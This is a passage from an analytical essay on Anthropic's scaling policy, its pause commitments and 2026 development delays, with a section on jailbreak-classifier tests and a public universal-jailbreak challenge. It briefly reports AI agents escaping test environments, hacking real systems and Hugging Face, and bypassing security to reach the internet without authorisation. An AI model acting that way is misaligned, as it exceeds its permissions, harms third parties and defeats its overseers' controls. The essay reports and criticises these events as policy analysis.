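| Both continue | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| The careful developer pauses and its rival carries on as before | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% |
| The careful developer pauses and its rival becomes more dangerous | 0.5% | 9% | 9.5% |

The pause lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points if the rival carries on as before, but raises it by 1.5 points if the rival's risk rises to 9%. The pause leaves the total unchanged if the rival's risk rises by a quarter, to 7.5%.

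The choice between them depends on how much the pause is assumed to change the rival's risk. The rival might attract the careful company's customers, investors and staff, and use them to move faster. It might also lose access to safety research that the careful company would have published. Anthropic fears roughly these effects. But a careless developer that has been copying the leader or racing against it may slow down when the leader stops. If its risk fell to 5%, the total would be only 5.5%.

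Governments could also change the result. GovAI thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky thought that while the evidence remained ambiguous, most people would see a lone pause as crying wolf. He did not rule out that stopping alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be best, but he did not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

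The length of the pause also matters. A rival can't take many customers or hire many researchers during a two-week pause, but it might do both during a three-year one. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against the long pause that Karnofsky feared the old policy would require than against a short one. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic didn't estimate how much more dangerous its rivals would become in either case. It said that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe, which is true, but a lone pause could also make it safer.

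### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as saying the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Many people who had followed the policy closely saw it differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, aysja, said that Anthropic had broken "a meaningful promise". The commenter argued that readers had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments altogether, and that some had made career decisions based on those commitments. Karnofsky replied that he would always have expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He was surprised that people had given so few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

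Habryka recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Nobody had told him that the commitment depended on other companies making the same one. If it did, he argued, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. He said Karnofsky was an exception, and had always been clear with him that the commitment was weaker than the other employees described.

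In 2023, Hubinger insisted that the conditions for a pause were plain. He later said he had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. Habryka replied that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they did not. Hubinger is right that the 2023 text set out conditions and a procedure for amending them. But when a company calls something a commitment, people reasonably expect the company to keep it even when doing so becomes inconvenient.

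At least one employee, Drake Thomas, agreed that the company had given the wrong impression. He said that much of the original text, and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including on his own part. He still considered the new policy a substantial improvement, and wished that more people would criticise what was in it.

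### Whether it was better to admit it

GovAI's analysts first reacted rather negatively, then came to a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its commitment to pause and follow it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for dangerous rivals, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures such as Risk Reports. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

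That is a good argument for telling the truth about the old commitment, but a weaker one for the new policy. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small, so the incentive that worried GovAI remains. The disclosures and the requirement for board and trust approval may restrain it somewhat. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals.

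Mowshowitz agreed that it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break its commitments quietly when a new model was ready. But he did not think that honesty, or even a good reason, excused the company from the consequences of breaking promises that people had relied on. The 2024 exception applied when another developer was passing a threshold without protections. Mowshowitz thought the new position went well beyond that, because Anthropic was now willing to pass the thresholds first.

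Habryka took a similar view. He thought the old policy had been unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he did not want the RSP to be its reason for stopping, because a company that had committed itself to a pause by mistake would seem to be holding others back only to avoid losing.

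David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, defended the change itself as well as its honesty. He thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement among several countries. By 2026 he no longer thought such an agreement was plausible, and he believed that racing gave most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome. Like the conclusion of the two-developer example, his view depends on the assumption that rivals would use a lone developer's restraint to do something worse.

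### What other companies might learn from it

Several critics worried more about Anthropic's imitators than about Anthropic itself. Many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and GovAI feared that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Mowshowitz thought that if the most safety-conscious developer said cooperation was impossible, others would be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. A company that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race too, so such an announcement can itself make cooperation less likely.

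Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports but was concerned about losing a threshold that could temporarily halt development. Without one, the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. This is a particular problem for a policy based on comparison with rivals, because if every developer becomes slightly less careful each year, each can still report that it is no worse than the others.

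Critics also objected that Anthropic was treating the political climate as something it could not influence. One argued that Amodei had spent years dismissing a pause in his essays, and that he could create some of the missing political will by saying that a pause was possible and desirable. GovAI argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, a company that gives this as its reason for not pausing should be pressing harder for regulation. Amodei partly did so in September 2026, when he called for slower progress.

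One of Mowshowitz's readers was distressed that people criticised Anthropic for breaking safety promises more harshly than they criticised OpenAI, which the reader thought had hardly taken safety seriously at all. If critics punish only companies that make promises, companies are safest promising nothing. But promises are worthless if nobody minds when a company breaks them, and public anger was the main thing that could have enforced Anthropic's.

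Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by the time of the rewrite the market had fallen to roughly zero. Mowshowitz expected the company to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so.

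## What happened when models neared the thresholds

Anthropic's first scare over a biological threshold came before any of its models had needed ASL-3 safeguards. Staff feared that a new model could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. They spent almost a week checking and decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, so Anthropic released it a little later than planned. This was similar to the 2023 policy's provision for tests that proved too conservative. Anthropic could not rule out the danger with Claude Opus 4.

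### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same day. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. But since October 2024 its policy had required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not show this.

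In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average. People who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%. The effect was large, but the trial tested only written plans. Someone may describe a laboratory procedure correctly and still be unable to carry it out, so the result was worrying but not conclusive.

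Nothing had to stop, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready for the launch. Sonnet 4 stayed under the ASL-2 standard.

The main new barrier to misuse was a set of classifiers that screened conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic had tested earlier versions on an older Claude model, using 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past its training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but required about 24% more computing power.

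If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 4.4% success rate who made 100 of them would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore also had to notice people who kept trying. It worried most about a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer almost any dangerous question, because building a weapon requires many answers. In February 2025 it invited the public to look for one. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the problem. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. These tests used prototypes, so they are only a rough guide to how well the classifiers protected Opus 4.

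Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held model weights. Weights are very large files, so these limits would slow a theft and give the company more time to notice it. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day could leave, the theft would take 100 days.

### The security change of 14 May

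Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard already excluded insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", in effect any employees with access, even for a limited time, to systems that process model weights. The company still had to protect the weights from its other employees.

Anthropic presented this as a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspected otherwise, because the excluded group might include most of the technical staff. He welcomed the safeguards but objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

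The episode can still count as a success for the policy, which worked as supporters of RSPs had hoped. Anthropic had promised not to release a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until it had them in place. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need these safeguards, and three months later it had them.

That account fits the classifiers well, since Anthropic had spent months building them and inviting people to attack them. It fits the security standard less well, because Anthropic excluded theft by employees who handle the weights only when the standard was about to apply. There is a decent argument for the exclusion, since it is very hard to stop people from stealing something they need for their jobs, but this was just as true when Anthropic wrote the standard in October 2024.

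If Anthropic already met the old standard on 14 May, it did not need to change the standard, except perhaps to tidy the wording. If it did not meet the standard, the old wording would have required interim measures or a delay. The timing makes this second possibility hard to dismiss, and in that case Anthropic may have avoided a pause by amending the standard.

### Models held back in 2026

By the spring of 2026, computer security had become as pressing a concern as biology. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws was worrying because attackers could use it too. Anthropic wanted better safeguards against cyberattacks before it offered models of this strength to everyone. It said its scaling policy had not required it to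 restrict the release.

The company later dealt with the problem by selling one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allowed the company to offer it to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations must apply to use it, and the company checks that they work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

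On 10 June, Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models that did not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days later.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before release, but the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

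Anthropic could end a pause under an RSP by deciding that its own safeguards were good enough, but it could not end the June restriction that way. It is much less clear what standard the models had to meet before the government let them return. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders could not compare the government's decision with published conditions, as they could under an RSP, though nobody can enforce an RSP's conditions.

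Amodei seems to want to avoid a repeat. In his November essay, as quoted by Lifland, he proposes that the government be able to block releases, internal deployments and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Companies also stopped work because of their models' actions. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments over the summer, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Anthropic's pause followed unauthorised actions by Claude. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

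OpenAI's delay resembles the conditional pause of 2023 in that a danger sign led a developer to put off training. But the 2023 policy's tests were meant to give warning earlier, while a model was still too weak to cause serious trouble. OpenAI acted after a model had broken out of its restrictions.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei warned that AI systems capable of improving themselves could arrive within years, according to a timeline in The Next Web. By September, he thought this self-improvement had begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

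His other reason was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents broke into it during a cybersecurity evaluation without being asked to. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale of damage that Anthropic's 2023 policy called catastrophic.

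Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He pointed out that some agreements between competing companies are legally difficult and need government support.

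Under pacing, as he defined it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It is close to what supporters of RSPs wanted in 2023, with the addition of outside evaluators.

Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that one or two extra years before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

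Amodei is probably right that researchers can learn more from models that actually misbehave. But a pause can also give governments time to write rules, which they can do without a better model to study. He himself gives public deliberation as a reason for slowing down now.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the proposal. Dave Karpf was more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. This is a good reason for somebody other than Amodei to set the pace, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

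### The October roadmap

In a 19 October update to its roadmap, Anthropic wrote that policies meant to stop the deployment of dangerous models might also need to address the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company set a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a framework for this or explain why it had not. It also planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

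RSPs have a gap because each capability threshold applies to one model at a time. If each model passes its tests but the next one arrives in half the time, safety researchers can lose time to study each model without any model crossing a threshold. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

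Anthropic can meet the deadline by explaining why it has nothing to publish. The deadline also falls in the month when the company hopes to begin pretraining its next generation of models. Anthropic could therefore start the run before it has said how fast it thinks it should go.

### What Anthropic halted in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced several restrictions together, and news reports sometimes ran them into one. They apply to different stages of a model's life and do not all end in the same way:

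| What Anthropic restricted | Reason | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Classifiers that meet the company's standard for such models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | The company was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Anthropic limited the model's use while this work went on |
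| Pretraining of the next generation | Security of the weights and the quality of alignment fell short of a new, higher standard | Satisfactory progress by January; otherwise the delay continues |
| Use of each newly trained frontier model in research to improve capabilities | An experiment in slowing AI's contribution to its own successors | 14 days pass |

The halt to releases has no end date. Amodei wrote that it would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", and that it had pushed back some launches. He described the standard the classifiers must meet only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they need to block, say, 99% of attacks or 99.9%. Customers keep the models they already have, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that the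 company had withdrawn nothing.

Some work on new models also continues. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not paused its smaller-scale research and development, and that this would let it "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". When the large training run starts, it can use any better methods researchers have found by then.

The 14-day wait is the only restriction with a fixed length, and it ends regardless of what anyone learns during it. In that respect it is more like the six-month halt proposed in the 2023 open letter than like a conditional pause.

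Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. Just before its stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself.

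A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know the delay was real. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter answered that somebody inside would expose such a serious public lie. The outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work at Anthropic may offer a better safeguard. They have access like an employee's, so they should be able to find out whether the run has started. It would be harder to establish that Anthropic would otherwise have started it in November.

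### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. By his figures, Anthropic is giving up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if it makes up none of the delay.

Lifland measured the delay differently and arrived at a much smaller estimate: the pause would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect. The estimates differ mainly because research continues during the pause. If better algorithms bring dangerous capabilities closer, and researchers keep improving them, starting one training run late changes little.

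He expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait, because it would apply again to each new model. He predicted that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These medians have wide uncertainty and come from a model of a process that nobody has observed.

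So the six weeks may be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow AI as a whole. They could still reduce the risk if the company uses them for Amodei's stated purpose, which was to make the weights harder to steal and the next Claude better behaved. But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that he said in September could make a great difference.

### Whether a conditional pause is the right law

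Amodei rejected any general stop to AI development on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. But he would like a law that imposes a form of conditional pause. He described two ways to slow the field. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or they could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Johnson reported that Amodei was open to both but more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Anthropic had made the same argument for its own policy in 2023.

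Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. A regulator can apply it without deciding whether a model is dangerous, whereas Amodei's version requires someone to judge each company's case for continuing. Lifland thinks people will inevitably dispute such judgements, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. Opus 4 illustrates the problem, since Anthropic ran its tests and still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

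A limit on computing power gives a company less reason to improve its safeguards than Amodei's rule does, because the company faces the same limit however careful it is. That incentive matters if developers could make their models safe with enough effort. If they would not know how, an incentive will not help much and time matters more. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, so he puts time first. He still supports giving governments the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

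Lifland's own pause is also conditional. It is meant to make room for talks on an international slowdown, and he thinks it would also show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. His pause could therefore end because of what a rival does, with the safety problem unsolved, much like the delay in Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Unlike that policy, his plan calls for a determined attempt at an agreement first.

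Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with Amodei at a more basic level. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepted that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he considered even the best standard Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate", and thought the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

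Amodei replies that a leading company can push the rest of the industry to improve. He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he grants in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz points out that this weakens the case for racing. It also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments against pausing alone, since a company that fell somewhat behind would keep some of its influence.

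Mowshowitz was more positive about the proposed law. He strongly agreed with Amodei that a federal act should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. He also agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

### Whether a policy has ever stopped a training run

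No developer is known to have stopped training because its own published policy required it. In May 2025, Anthropic had its safeguards ready, after narrowing one of the standards. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training or related work after their models misbehaved, but neither is known to have done so because of a capability threshold.

In November 2026, Anthropic put off a major training run until its security and alignment improved, which comes closest to what people imagined in 2023. Amodei did not cite the scaling policy when he announced the delay, and the policy probably did not require it. The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that its models are safe, but Amodei described a close race among the leading companies. The second is when all the relevant competitors have better safeguards,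 which he did not suggest.

Anthropic did more than it had promised. In February it declined to commit to pausing alone, but nine months later it delayed its own training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is evidence against critics who expected competition to override everything else. But because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could resume training whenever it chose, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy what would make it stop next time.

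The delay has not yet shown how much Anthropic is willing to lose. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. The price may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic would face a harder test in January if the security work were unfinished and a competitor had just released a stronger model.
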